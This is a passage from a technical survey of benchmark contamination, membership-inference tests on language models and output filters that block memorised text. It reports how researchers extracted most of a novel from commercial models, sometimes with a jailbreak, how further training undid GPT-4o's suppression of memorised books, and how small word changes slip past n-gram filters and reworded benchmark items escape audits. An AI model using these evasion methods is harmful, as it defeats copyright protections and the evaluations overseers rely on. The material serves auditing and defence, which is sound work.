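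The method found reworded HumanEval tasks in several real training sets. CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 examples that an OpenAI model had generated, contained reworded versions of 12.8% of the tasks. Finding a reworded task in a training set therefore doesn't prove cheating, since a model can produce something close to a benchmark question without being asked to.

### Semantic duplicates in an open training corpus

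In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) ran a larger search of this kind, using the training data that Olmo 3's developers publish. They looked for semantic duplicates, meaning training examples that differ in wording from a test item but teach a model how to solve it. These include both rewordings of the item and more general problems with the same solution.

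They found semantic duplicates for every MBPP task and for 76% of problems from CodeForces, a site for programming competitions. The overlap rules that developers use would have removed very few of the duplicate pairs:

| Method | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| 13-gram rule from GPT-3 | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| 50-character rule from GPT-4 | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| Olmo 3's own procedure | 5.8% | 0.1% |
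| All tested methods combined | 10.9% | 0.6% |

Xu and colleagues found that at most 1.4% of MBPP was dirty in any of the collections above. The two studies searched different data, but their results probably differ mainly because they define contamination differently. MBPP contains simple tasks such as flattening a nested list, and any large collection of code will include solutions to many of them.

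The CodeForces figure is less certain than the MBPP one. A problem counted as contaminated if the judge accepted any of its 100 closest matches, so each problem had many chances of a false match, as with repeated tests in a windowed filter. If the judge wrongly accepted just 1.4% of candidates, and the errors were independent, about 76% of problems would have at least one false match. In a check against human labels, the first judge accepted up to 5.5% of pairs that were not duplicates. The team had a stronger model review the accepted pairs to reduce these errors, but did not report an error rate for the two stages together. The closest match alone was a duplicate for 28% of CodeForces problems and about 90% of MBPP tasks, and false matches affect these figures much less. Other errors would make the figures too low, since the judge missed 30% of one type of CodeForces duplicate and the team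 searched only 1% of the pretraining data.

Embedding about 260 gigabytes of text took two days on eight H100 processors, or roughly 380 processor-hours. At $2 per processor-hour, that costs less than $800. Most of the text was the 1% sample, so embedding the full corpus would take nearly a hundred times as much computation. This would be easily affordable for a large developer but too expensive for many outside auditors.

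### When contamination helps on questions the model has not seen

Spiesberger and colleagues also tested how semantic duplicates affect scores. They used half of MuSR's murder mysteries, a set of long stories that test reasoning, and trained Olmo 3 on either exact copies or new stories with the same logic. Both kinds of training raised accuracy from 66% to about 87%, on the half used for training and on the other half. Training on similar texts that were not duplicates made little difference.

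The last step of the overlap procedure, which compares the score on all items with the score on clean ones, can badly underestimate the effect of contamination. After training on exact copies of half the test items, the model scored 87.9% on that half and 87.3% on the other. The comparison would give an estimated gain of 0.3 points, although training had raised the score by more than 20.

In a more realistic test, the team trained three models on 10,000 examples, including four semantic duplicates for each of 125 MuSR questions. Scores on the other 125 questions were 10 to 11 points higher than after training without duplicates. For Olmo 3, part of that difference arose because its score fell during training without duplicates.

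Higher scores on unseen questions might mean that the model learned to reason better, so the team also tested a different set of detective puzzles. Scores on those puzzles did not change after the first experiment, but Olmo 3 scored close to chance on them, so they were a poor test of improvement. Duplicates of MBPP tasks raised accuracy on HumanEval from 55% to 67%, which suggests that the model had learned something useful about programming. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, semantic duplicates did not raise scores and sometimes lowered them.

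Whether to call such training contamination depends on what the score is meant to measure. If the model has practised thousands of similar tasks, its score will overstate how well it handles unfamiliar problems, though this may not matter to someone who only needs short Python functions.

Searching for exact copies is still worthwhile. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic's test set, word for word, in one of Olmo 3's training datasets. Olmo's developers had reported a ZebraLogic score and have since corrected the error.

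### Benchmarks that developers stopped using

Sometimes contamination is so extensive that developers drop a benchmark. The GPT-3 team left out five language-modelling benchmarks because the training data contained almost all of their text.

A more recent case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which a model must fix a real fault in open-source software. OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. It had used GPT-5 to question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the tasks. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks.

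Xu and colleagues found almost no SWE-bench descriptions in their web crawls, with a dirty rate of 0.2% or less. But many developers also train on the software repositories that the tasks came from, so searching only web pages can miss contamination.

The benchmark had problems besides contamination. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that an earlier model often failed, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Some tests required a function name that the description never mentioned. A model that remembered the original fix from its training data could pass these tests, while a correct solution that used a different name would fail.

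OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement and found fewer signs of contamination in it, but later withdrew that advice after estimating that about 30% of the new benchmark's tasks were also broken. OpenAI now hopes that experienced developers will write new benchmarks specifically for testing models.

### What an outside auditor can check

A search can usually find traces of accidental contamination. Benchmark questions appear on quiz sites, in research papers and in copies of the benchmark, often with their answers. A benchmark's creators can include a canary string, a unique marker that lets developers find and remove files containing the benchmark. OpenAI recommends strictly filtering out files with these markers and suggests password-protecting published benchmarks.

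A developer who rewords questions on purpose can remove both the markers and the long matches. They also control which data the auditor receives. This changes the value of each check:

| Check | Accidental contamination | Deliberate rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Exact search of the training data | Finds copies, often with answers | Finds little |
| Embedding search and a judge | Finds many reworded copies | Can find them, if the developer supplies all the data |
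| New questions in the same format | A lower score suggests memorisation | The score may stay high |
| A related benchmark in another format | A much lower score suggests narrow training | The same |

Testing a model on new questions can fail to reveal that it trained on duplicates of benchmark questions, because training on duplicates of half of MuSR raised scores just as much on the other half. A related benchmark can reveal this kind of narrow improvement, but only if the model scores well above chance on it and the two benchmarks are similarly difficult. An auditor without access to the training data can also use tests that infer what it contains from the model's probabilities.

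Even with full access, an auditor will find it hard to prove intent. One test is to search for questions from several benchmarks of similar age and subject, including some whose scores the developer does not publish. If reworded questions are common only for the benchmarks whose scores are published, accident is a less likely explanation. The auditor also needs evidence that the data is complete, such as training logs whose token counts match the files and cryptographic fingerprints that the developer recorded before training began.

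## Inferring from a model's likelihoods what it was trained on

Many developers keep their training data secret, so an outside auditor cannot search it for benchmark questions or copyrighted books. The auditor can still measure how well the model predicts a given text. Unusually low perplexity may mean the text was in the training data. This test is a form of membership inference, in which texts in the training data are members and all others are non-members.

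These methods need the probability that the model assigns to each token in a text the auditor supplies. Anyone can compute these probabilities for a model with downloadable weights, but many commercial services do not provide them.

### Raw loss and the zlib ratio

The simplest score is the model's loss on a text, which is the average surprisal per token. A text with low loss is more likely to have been in the training data, but text can also be easy to predict for other reasons.

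Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, had GPT-2 generate 200,000 passages of 256 tokens each and ranked them by perplexity. Some of the lowest-scoring passages were memorised, such as the full text of a common software licence. Most of the low-scoring passages that weren't memorised repeated one phrase, such as "I love you". Human writing causes the same problem. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) scored short snippets written by people, and the two with the lowest perplexity each consisted of one repeated string.

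Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues corrected for repetition by dividing the loss by the text's compressed length:

zlib ratio = loss(x) / zlib(x)

Suppose three passages have 256 tokens each. One repeats "I love you." 64 times, one is a memorised article, and one is new prose. Zlib shrinks the repetitive passage to about 26 bytes. The two prose passages have about 1,000 characters each. Gzip reduced the human-written texts in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) to 54% of their size, and at that ratio each prose passage would shrink to about 550 bytes. The losses in the table are invented but plausible.

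| Passage | Loss (bits per token) | Compressed size (bytes) | Ratio × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated phrase | 0.2 | 26 | 7.7 |
| Memorised article | 0.5 | 550 | 0.9 |
| New prose | 4.0 | 550 | 7.3 |

The repeated phrase looks the most memorised by loss alone. Dividing the loss by compressed length moves the phrase to last place, because a text with so little content is expected to have a low loss. The memorised article has a low ratio because GPT-2 predicts it easily and zlib cannot compress it much.

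The correction helped considerably on GPT-2. For each score and each way of generating text, the researchers searched the web for 100 of the 1,000 top-ranked passages, and OpenAI confirmed matches against the training data. The table shows how many of each 100 were memorised.

| Score | Ordinary sampling | More varied sampling | Prompted with web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 9 | 3 | 39 |
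| Zlib ratio | 59 | 46 | 67 |
| Comparison with the smallest GPT-2 | 41 | 42 | 58 |

These figures measure precision among the highest-ranked passages, so they do not show how much memorised text each score missed. The task was also easier than most audits, because a passage that GPT-2 reproduces word for word must have left a strong trace in the model, while most training texts leave a much weaker one.

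Zlib also corrects only for repetition, so a licence or news headline that appears on thousands of web pages still gets a low ratio. Most of the text found with zlib was widely copied like this. Only one item was a random-looking string, such as an identifier, compared with 13 when the smallest GPT-2 was used instead. In *Bag of Tricks for Training Data Extraction from Language Models* (2023), the ratio only marginally improved the ranking of possible continuations, probably because continuations of one prompt differ little in how repetitive they are.

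### Min-K% and reference models

Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed looking only at a text's least likely tokens. They expected an unseen text to contain a few words that surprise the model, and a text from the training data to contain fewer. Their score, Min-K%, is the average log-probability of the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities:

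Min-K%(x) = (1/|S|) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), for the tokens xᵢ in S

Here S is the set of least likely tokens, and a higher score suggests that the text was in the training data. The researchers tried several values of k and chose 20.

Suppose one ten-token text has eight tokens with a loss of 2 bits each and two with 3 bits each, while another has eight with 0.5 bits and two with 9 bits. Both texts have an average loss of 2.2 bits per token. With k set to 20, Min-K% uses only the two least likely tokens in each text, which average 3 bits in the first and 9 bits in the second. It therefore ranks the first, more even text as more likely to have been in the training data.

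The team tested Min-K% on WikiMIA, a set of Wikipedia articles about events. The members came from before 2017 and the non-members from 2023 or later, after the models were trained. Min-K% had an average AUC of 0.72, against 0.67 for perplexity and 0.65 for the zlib ratio. On excerpts from books, its AUC was 0.88.

A reference model, meaning a second language model, can correct for more kinds of easy text than zlib can. The score is the difference between the two losses:

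difference = loss under the target model − loss under the reference model

If a technical passage has a loss of 5 bits under both the target model and a reference model, it is hard to predict. If the target's loss is only 3 bits while the reference's is still 5, the target may have trained on the passage. The reference model should have learned from similar data without having seen the same texts. This is difficult to arrange because most developers collect text from the same web. Duan, Suri and colleagues tried several reference models in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) and found that most worked poorly.

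### What happens when members and non-members are alike

Duan and colleagues tested these scores on Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile. The Pile's creators had set aside a test portion, so members and non-members could come from the same sources and period. Duan and colleagues then repeated the test with two other sets of non-members, one limited to texts that shared at most 20% of their 7-grams with the training data and the other taken from newer articles. The table gives AUCs for Wikipedia text and the 12-billion-parameter Pythia.

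| Score | Same sources and period | Low overlap with training data | Newer articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.516 | 0.666 | 0.680 |
| Zlib ratio | 0.524 | 0.631 | 0.607 |
| Min-K% | 0.517 | 0.644 | 0.719 |
| Reference model | 0.579 | 0.677 | 0.796 |

When members (texts in the training data) and non-members were alike, the scores distinguished them little better than guessing. The scores did better for the same model when the non-members were less like the training data. Newer articles mention new people, products and events, which are harder for any older model to predict, so a threshold set on such articles mostly reflects how old a text is.

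The study suggests two reasons for the weak results. Developers usually train on each text about once, among billions of others, so a single text has little effect on the model. Non-members also share much of their wording with members. On average, more than 30% of the 7-grams in the Wikipedia non-members occurred somewhere in the training data. Results were near chance except on code, where AUCs reached 0.69 for the 12-billion-parameter model.

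Small edits can also hide the fact that a model was trained on a text. The researchers replaced 5% of the tokens in training texts with similar words and scored the altered texts by loss. A threshold with a 10% false positive rate flagged only about 2.5% of them as training data. A likelihood score would therefore be a poor way to find reworded benchmark questions.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckMIABench*, ran a cleaner test that uses the order of training. Pythia's developers shuffled the data before training and saved copies of the model during training. For any saved copy, the texts it had already been trained on are members and the texts used later are non-members. Because the data was shuffled, the two groups do not differ systematically. Loss, the zlib ratio, Min-K% and a later variant called Min-K%++ all had AUCs between 0.489 and 0.513 on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters,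 and none was significantly better than chance.

### Baselines that never query the model

If the members in a test set are older than the non-members, a detector can separate them without any information from the model. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) tested "blind" baselines that read only the text. One looked for dates, another was a classifier based on word counts, and a third searched for rare words and phrases that were more common in members. On all eight published test sets in the paper, a blind baseline beat the best reported attack.

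| Test set | Measure | Best reported attack | Blind baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Detection at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| arXiv papers, all earlier months against one month | Detection at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv papers, one month against the next | Detection at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Project Gutenberg books | Detection at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |

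Checking whether an article mentioned a date in 2023 or later identified 52.3% of WikiMIA's members at a 5% false positive rate. For the arXiv papers in the third row, the baseline guessed that a paper was a member if everything it cited was from before 2022. Text differed even between papers one month apart. Papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4" or a label used for submissions to a conference that month.

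The comparison with blind classifiers is a test of the dataset. It would be an unfair way to rank the methods, because the classifiers had labelled examples to learn from, which loss and Min-K% do not need. A blind classifier has no access to the model, so it cannot detect membership and should do no better than guessing. If it does well, the labels are predictable from the text alone, and an attack's success on that dataset is not evidence that it detects membership. The attack might still work, but showing this requires a dataset whose labels cannot be predicted from the text.

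*LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) provides more direct evidence against Min-K%. On two parts of the Pile where members and non-members were comparable, Min-K% had an AUC of about 0.4, so it ranked non-members above members more often than not.

A word-count classifier takes seconds to train, so researchers can easily run one before they report a membership result. Wang and colleagues did this for their own data, and their best blind classifiers had AUCs between 0.490 and 0.505, as expected if the two groups are alike.

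### Stronger attacks with thousands of reference models

Membership inference may have given weak results because the attacks used were weak. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested this with LiRA, one of the strongest known attacks. They trained more than 4,000 models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on random subsets of a large web corpus, so a text's date could not reveal whether a model had been trained on it.

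LiRA works as follows:

1. The attacker trains many reference models, each on a random half of the available texts.
2. For a given text, the attacker collects its losses under the models that trained on it and under those that did not.
3. The attacker fits a normal distribution to each group of losses.
4. The score is the probability density of the target model's loss under the first distribution, divided by its density under the second.

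Suppose a text has an average loss of 2.9 under models that trained on it and 3.0 under models that didn't, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups. If its loss under the target model is 2.85, the score is e^(−0.125) / e^(−1.125), or about 2.7, which means this loss is about 2.7 times as likely if the target model trained on the text as if it didn't.

With 128 reference models for each target, AUCs ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 on models trained for one pass over an amount of data suited to their size. More passes made membership easier to detect. For one model, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten.

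Even the most confident predictions were often wrong. Of the 1,000 texts with the highest scores for one model, 713 were in its training data, when guessing would give about 500. Predictions for individual texts could also change when the researchers retrained the model with the data in a different order, which would make the method weak evidence in a dispute over a single document. The scores also didn't predict what the model would reproduce. For the easiest of those 713 texts to extract, an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of extracting the next 50 tokens.

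Hayes and colleagues regard these results as an upper bound on what more practical attacks could achieve in the same setting. The bound may not hold for larger models, because they memorise more. However, an outside auditor could not run LiRA on a large commercial model, because the attack requires training many similar models on similar data.

### The link to machine-text detection

Programs that detect machine-written text also look for text that a model finds unusually easy to predict. Koike, Dugan and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks*, prove that the same statistic is optimal for both tasks under certain assumptions:

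Λ(x) = P_M(x) / P_Q(x)

P_M(x) is the probability that the model gives to a text x, and P_Q(x) is the probability that a person would write it. By a standard theorem, the best test between two possible sources of a text compares the probabilities they give to it, so the best test for machine-written text compares P_M(x) with P_Q(x).

The argument for membership assumes a model that has learned the exact frequency of every text in its training data. If a text occurs k times among N training texts, then P_M(x) = k/N. Without deliberate inclusion, the number of copies follows a binomial distribution with an average of N × P_Q(x). If someone adds the text once, the other N − 1 places still fill by chance. Dividing the probability of k copies in the second case by its probability in the first gives:

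k / (N × P_Q(x)) = P_M(x) / P_Q(x)

For example, if a short text has a probability of two in a billion, a billion training texts should contain about two copies by chance. If the model's probability implies six copies, the ratio of implied to expected copies is 3.

Real models do not learn exact frequencies, and most are trained on each text only about once, so the proof does not show that this ratio is the best practical test. It does explain why so many of the scores have a similar form, since P_Q is unknown and both zlib and a reference model approximate it.

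Koike and colleagues ran 15 methods on both membership inference and machine-text detection and found that methods that ranked high on one task tended to rank high on the other (rank correlation 0.66). The best method on both was Binoculars, a machine-text detector that compares how surprising a text is with how surprising one model's predictions are to another. The zlib ratio came tenth for membership inference and fourteenth for machine-text detection. In their data, machine-written text was easier to compress as well as easier to predict, so dividing one measure by the other cancelled much of the difference. But in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, machine-written text had lower perplexity than human text and was harder to compress, so the division would have widened the gap.

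Machine-written text can also cause false alarms. Koike and colleagues cite earlier work in which membership tests often mistook it for training data. If a benchmark's creators used a model to write the questions, that model may assign them high likelihoods without having trained on them.

### A gradient-based test and its benchmarks

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Unfamiliar to Familiar*, replaced the likelihood score with measurements of the gradient, which specifies how training on a text would change the model's parameters. These changes should be smaller and more concentrated if the model was already trained on the text. Their method, GDS, calculates the gradient without changing the model, then records eight measurements of its size, position and concentration for many parts of the network. A small neural classifier, trained on labelled examples, uses these measurements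 to predict whether the text was in the training data. GDS needs access to the model's weights and took about a second for one text, compared with 0.07 seconds for perplexity.

On WikiMIA, with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, GDS did much better than the likelihood scores:

| Method | AUC | Detection at 5% false positives | AUC after deleting years from the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zlib ratio | 0.71 | 22% | Not reported |
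| Min-K% | 0.73 | 18% | 0.63 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.82 | 22% | 0.59 |
| GDS | 0.96 | 84% | 0.84 |

But the blind word-count classifier caught 94.7% of WikiMIA's members at the same false positive rate, so GDS's 84% is not evidence that it detects membership. The two studies split the data differently, but both trained a classifier on part of WikiMIA and tested it on the rest. Deleting years removes only the most obvious clue, since names and topics also reveal when someone wrote an article. GDS also transferred poorly between datasets, as a classifier trained on arXiv papers had an AUC of only 0.66 on WikiMIA.

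Several recent studies used test sets with the date flaw:

| Study | Test data | Does it avoid the date flaw? |
|---|---|---|
| Hayes and colleagues | Random subsets of a web corpus | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues | Shuffled data from before and after a saved copy | Yes |
| Koike and colleagues | MIMIR | Yes, but filtering may cause other differences |
| Zhang and colleagues | WikiMIA, BookMIA and two similar sets | No |
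| Zhang and colleagues | MIMIR | Yes, but apparently with heavy filtering |
| *Gap-K%* (2026) | WikiMIA | No |
| *Gap-K%* | MIMIR | Yes, with the same concern about filtering |

Duan and colleagues built the MIMIR collection from the Pile. Several of its versions leave out non-members that share many n-grams with the training data, which makes the remaining non-members easier to recognise. Wang and colleagues cite a word-count classifier that reached an AUC of 0.86 on some versions. Zhang and colleagues report that the zlib ratio with a Pythia model reached AUCs of 0.91 on code and 0.77 on medical papers. Duan and colleagues found similar values after strict filtering, but only 0.69 and 0.51 without it. On this data with Pythia, GDS outperformed the best other method by only 1.3% on average.

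### Pooling evidence over a whole dataset

A score that is nearly useless for one text can still be informative about thousands. If scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, an AUC of 0.52 means that members score about 0.07 standard deviations higher than non-members on average. With n suspected texts and n texts known to be non-members, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2/n) standard deviations. For the expected difference to be three times the standard error:

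n = 2 × (3 / 0.07)² ≈ 3,700

An auditor would therefore need about 3,700 independent texts in each group. A news archive or large benchmark could supply that many.

*LLM Dataset Inference* tests whole datasets in this way, using a selected combination of membership scores. In *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) combine paragraph scores into a result for a document or a collection. They conclude that existing methods work on language models, but only when the auditor has many documents to test.

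Pooling makes the choice of non-members even more important. If the known non-members are slightly newer than the suspected texts, the two groups' scores may also differ by 0.07 standard deviations, and a large sample will make that difference look highly significant. The safest comparison is a random sample that the owner set aside before publishing the rest. A benchmark's creators can easily keep some questions private, but an author who has published everything may have no suitable texts.

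### Testing the order of a benchmark

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) avoids the need for non-members by comparing a benchmark with shuffled copies of itself. The test assumes exchangeability, meaning that every order of the questions was equally likely before publication, which holds if the creators shuffled them.

1. The creators publish the questions in one particular order.
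2. If the model has never trained on the published file, it has no information about which order they chose. The published order should then be no more probable under the model than a random one, apart from chance.
3. If the training data contained the file, the model may have learned which question follows which, making the published order more probable.
4. The auditor measures the model's log-probability for the whole file in its published order and in m random orders.
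5. If h of the random orders have a higher log-probability than the published one, the p-value is (h + 1)/(m + 1).

If none of 99 random orders of the questions is more probable under the model than the published order, the p-value is 0.01, meaning that a model that had never seen the file would produce a result this extreme only 1% of the time. Every version contains the same questions, so their date, style and difficulty cannot explain the difference.

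The p-value in this version can never be lower than 1/(m + 1), so very strong evidence would require very many shuffles. Oren and colleagues therefore divide the benchmark into about 50 blocks of consecutive questions. They shuffle the questions within each block and subtract the average log-probability of the shuffled versions from that of the published order. They then use a t-test to check whether the average difference across blocks is above zero. If the average difference is 1 and the standard deviation is 2, the standard error is 2/√50, or 0.28, so the average is 3.5 standard errors above zero and the p-value is below 0.001.

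The team tested this on a model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on Wikipedia and ten benchmarks of up to about 1,000 questions each. They included each benchmark in the training data between one and 100 times. The test gave p-values near zero for every benchmark that appeared at least ten times, and it sometimes detected one that appeared only twice. They also tested four public models and found little evidence of widespread contamination.

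A significant result is strong evidence that the model learned from the file, provided the order was random. If the creators sorted the questions by subject, a model might assign the published order a higher likelihood simply because related questions are together. Auditors who test many benchmarks also need a stricter threshold, since 40 clean benchmarks would produce two false alarms on average at a threshold of 0.05. *Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks* (2024), which applied the test to open models, used 0.0013. It also compared models before and after instruction tuning to find out when any contamination occurred.

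A contaminated model can still produce a non-significant result. The model may have seen the file only once, or the developer may have shuffled the questions separately before training. The questions may also have come from many different web pages, which do not preserve the benchmark's order. Oren and colleagues designed the test for accidental contamination. It would not detect a developer who deliberately trained on reworded questions in a new order, because the model would not assign the published order a higher likelihood than shuffled ones.

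## Blocking memorised text in a model's outputs

Filtering outputs is simpler than testing for membership, because the operator already has the protected text and only needs to check whether the model's output copies it. This doesn't require the model's probabilities or any knowledge of how it learned the text.

### How the filter works

Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, built a filter called MemFree that works during generation:

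1. The operator stores every n-gram of the protected texts in an index.
2. The model proposes its next token.
3. The filter joins this token to the n − 1 tokens before it and looks up the result.
4. If the n-gram is in the index, the filter sets the token's probability to zero and the model chooses another. Otherwise the model keeps the token.

A simpler filter checks the finished text and withholds it if it contains a match. In 2022, GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, had an optional filter of this kind that looked for matches of about 150 characters. Unlike such a filter, MemFree still gives the user an answer, but the operator needs control of the model's token choices.

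The index can be a Bloom filter, which takes much less space than the text. It is a row of m bits, all 0 at first. To store an n-gram, the program applies k hash functions, each of which turns the n-gram into a position in the row, and sets those k bits to 1. To look up an n-gram, it checks the same positions. If any bit is 0, the n-gram is certainly not in the index. If all are 1, it probably is, but other n-grams may have set those bits. A Bloom filter therefore never misses a stored n-gram, but it sometimes reports a match by mistake. With N stored n-grams, the chance of a false match is:

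f ≈ (1 − e^(−kN/m))^k

The best choice of k is about (m/N) × ln 2, which gives a size of:

m = −N × ln f / (ln 2)²

A Bloom filter that holds a billion n-grams with a 1% chance of a false match needs about 9.6 billion bits, or 1.2 gigabytes, and 7 hash functions. Ippolito and colleagues indexed the Pile, about 800 gigabytes of text, by storing only the 10-grams that occurred at least ten times. Their filter took up 1.6 gigabytes, whereas storing every 10-gram would have taken 40.5 gigabytes. Ten thousand lookups took 50 milliseconds on one processor core.

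With an error rate of 1% per lookup, a filter that checks every token would find about five false matches in a 500-token answer. In MemFree, each false match only changes a word, but a filter that withheld any answer with a match would withhold more than 99% of harmless answers of this length. Reducing the share withheld to 0.1% would require an f of about two in a million and a filter nearly three times as large. Requiring several matches in a row would take less memory than enlarging the filter, because false matches rarely occur consecutively.

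### How long a match should be

A filter with a small n blocks common phrases, but raising n lets short copied passages through. Ippolito and colleagues chose ten tokens, which they considered cautious. Even at that length, their filter blocked the names of several American laws and the full title of a Beatles album.

The researchers also measured what share of the 10-grams in the correct answers to standard test questions matched the filter. In summaries of scientific papers, 1.4% matched, and most of these matches were probably false positives from the Bloom filter. The share was 3.0% for summaries of legislation and 43% for one Russian dataset. The model's tokenizer was designed for English and splits foreign words into many pieces, so ten tokens may cover only a few Russian words. A service that handles several languages should measure matches in words or characters instead of tokens.

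Researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, before claiming that a model has memorised a text, because shorter matches may be coincidences (Cooper, 2026, *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*). A filter can use a lower minimum because a false match may only change the wording of an answer, whereas a researcher's false match could support a lawsuit.

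### Copies with a few changes

MemFree stopped nearly all exact copying. The 6-billion-parameter GPT-Neo reproduced more than 12,000 test passages word for word without it, but only four with it. Those four were too rare in the training data to be in the index.

Many of the filtered outputs were still close copies. When the filter blocks a token, the model can output a synonym, a misspelling or different punctuation, then continue with the memorised passage. Changing every tenth token is enough to avoid any 10-gram match. Most outputs in the study needed fewer than five changes in 50 tokens. With the filter in place, similarity to the original averaged about 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures shared word sequences.

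Copilot's filter also let through copies with small errors or different capitalisation or spacing. Other models could reproduce text in an altered format. For example, one version of GPT-3 closely copied 30 of 42 software licences in their original format, and between 13 and 25 when the capitalisation or spacing was different.

An operator can deal with some of these changes by removing capitals, spaces and punctuation from both texts before comparing them, as in searches for benchmark questions. Changed words require fuzzy matching. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, used this method:

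1. Find all the runs of words that the output and the book share, in the same order.
2. Join runs separated by at most two words, then discard any result with fewer than 20 matching words.
3. Join the remaining runs if they are at most ten words apart and similarly spaced in both texts, then discard any result with fewer than 100 matching words.

If a model copies 150 words but changes every tenth one, the longest exact match is nine words. Fuzzy matching joins the pieces into a single passage with 135 matching words.

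This method needs the book itself, because a Bloom filter does not record where an n-gram came from. It also takes far more computation than a lookup when there are many books to compare. To reduce the work, an operator could first search for short exact matches, then run the fuzzy comparison only on the books that contain them. The method will still miss a thorough paraphrase or a reordered passage.

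### How much text models still reproduce

Copyright cases have made these measurements important. Ahmed and colleagues report that American courts had decided two cases by January 2026. Both courts found that training can be fair use, and noted that the authors who sued had not shown substantial copying in the models' outputs. A German court found that both memorised text inside a model and copies in its output can infringe copyright, but that ruling was under appeal.

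Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models with downloadable weights on 200 books. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised some almost completely, including the first Harry Potter novel.

Ahmed and colleagues tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. The table shows how much of the same novel they recovered, counting only passages with at least 100 matching words.

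| Model | Share of the book recovered | Needed a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

The team chose mainly books that an earlier model had memorised heavily, but most of their experiments recovered no more than 10% of a book. They used different settings for each model, so the table does not rank the models. All four models are more than a year old, and newer ones may behave differently.

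During these tests, Gemini's output filter sometimes returned an empty response with a notice about reciting copyrighted material. A separate study, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026), found that the notice named the book and gave the position of the match, which suggests that Google compares outputs with stored copies. Despite the filter, Ahmed and colleagues recovered three-quarters of the novel over many responses. An operator that checks each response separately should also keep a running total of matches for each account.

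Liu and colleagues found that the standard GPT-4o never copied more than 26 words in a row from any of 81 books. After they trained it further on other books, it copied much longer passages, so its safety training had apparently suppressed the memorised text without removing it. They report that their retrained models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books.

Cooper, who also worked on the two book studies above, disputes that figure. The figure includes every match of five words or more, pooled over 100 attempts at each excerpt, and the prompts contained detailed summaries of the excerpts. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT-4o on invented stories instead, the model still scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale*, although its longest copied passage was only 18 words.

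A breakdown of the matches by length in one version of the paper supports much of this criticism. When the extra training used a different author's books, the average score was 48.5%, but only 5.6% of the matched words, or about 3% of a book, were in runs of at least 50 words. There were serious exceptions. For GPT-4o, for example, runs of that length covered 69% of *Coraline*.

These experiments were designed to extract text, and ordinary use produces much less copying. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested three models whose training data is public. With everyday sentences as prompts, at most 0.03% of outputs were complete copies of 50 tokens or more. The rate was 0.14–0.52% when the prompt was the opening of a training document. With no prompt, or only one common word, the models often copied as much as they did when given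 those openings, but most of the copied text was licences, code and templates. A filter that indexes a whole training set will block a lot of this harmless material, so it is better to index only the texts that need protection.

### Newer filters and their effect on answers

*Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes BloomScrub, a system that rewrites copied passages. It indexes every 25-character string in the protected texts and joins overlapping matches into quotations, so a 50-character quotation needs 26 matches in a row. If a quotation is too long, a language model rewrites the answer and BloomScrub checks it again. The system can refuse to answer if several rewrites fail.

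The team tested this on versions of Llama 3.1 8B that they had trained on news articles. The table shows the longest stretch of text in any answer that was copied from the rest of the article, and the F1 score on factual questions about the articles.

| Filter | Longest copy, New York Times | Longest copy, CNN | F1, New York Times | F1, CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 542 characters | 314 characters | 47.9% | 27.7% |
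| MemFree | 73 characters | 164 characters | 45.0% | 25.8% |
| BloomScrub | 54 characters | 50 characters | 47.8% | 27.7% |

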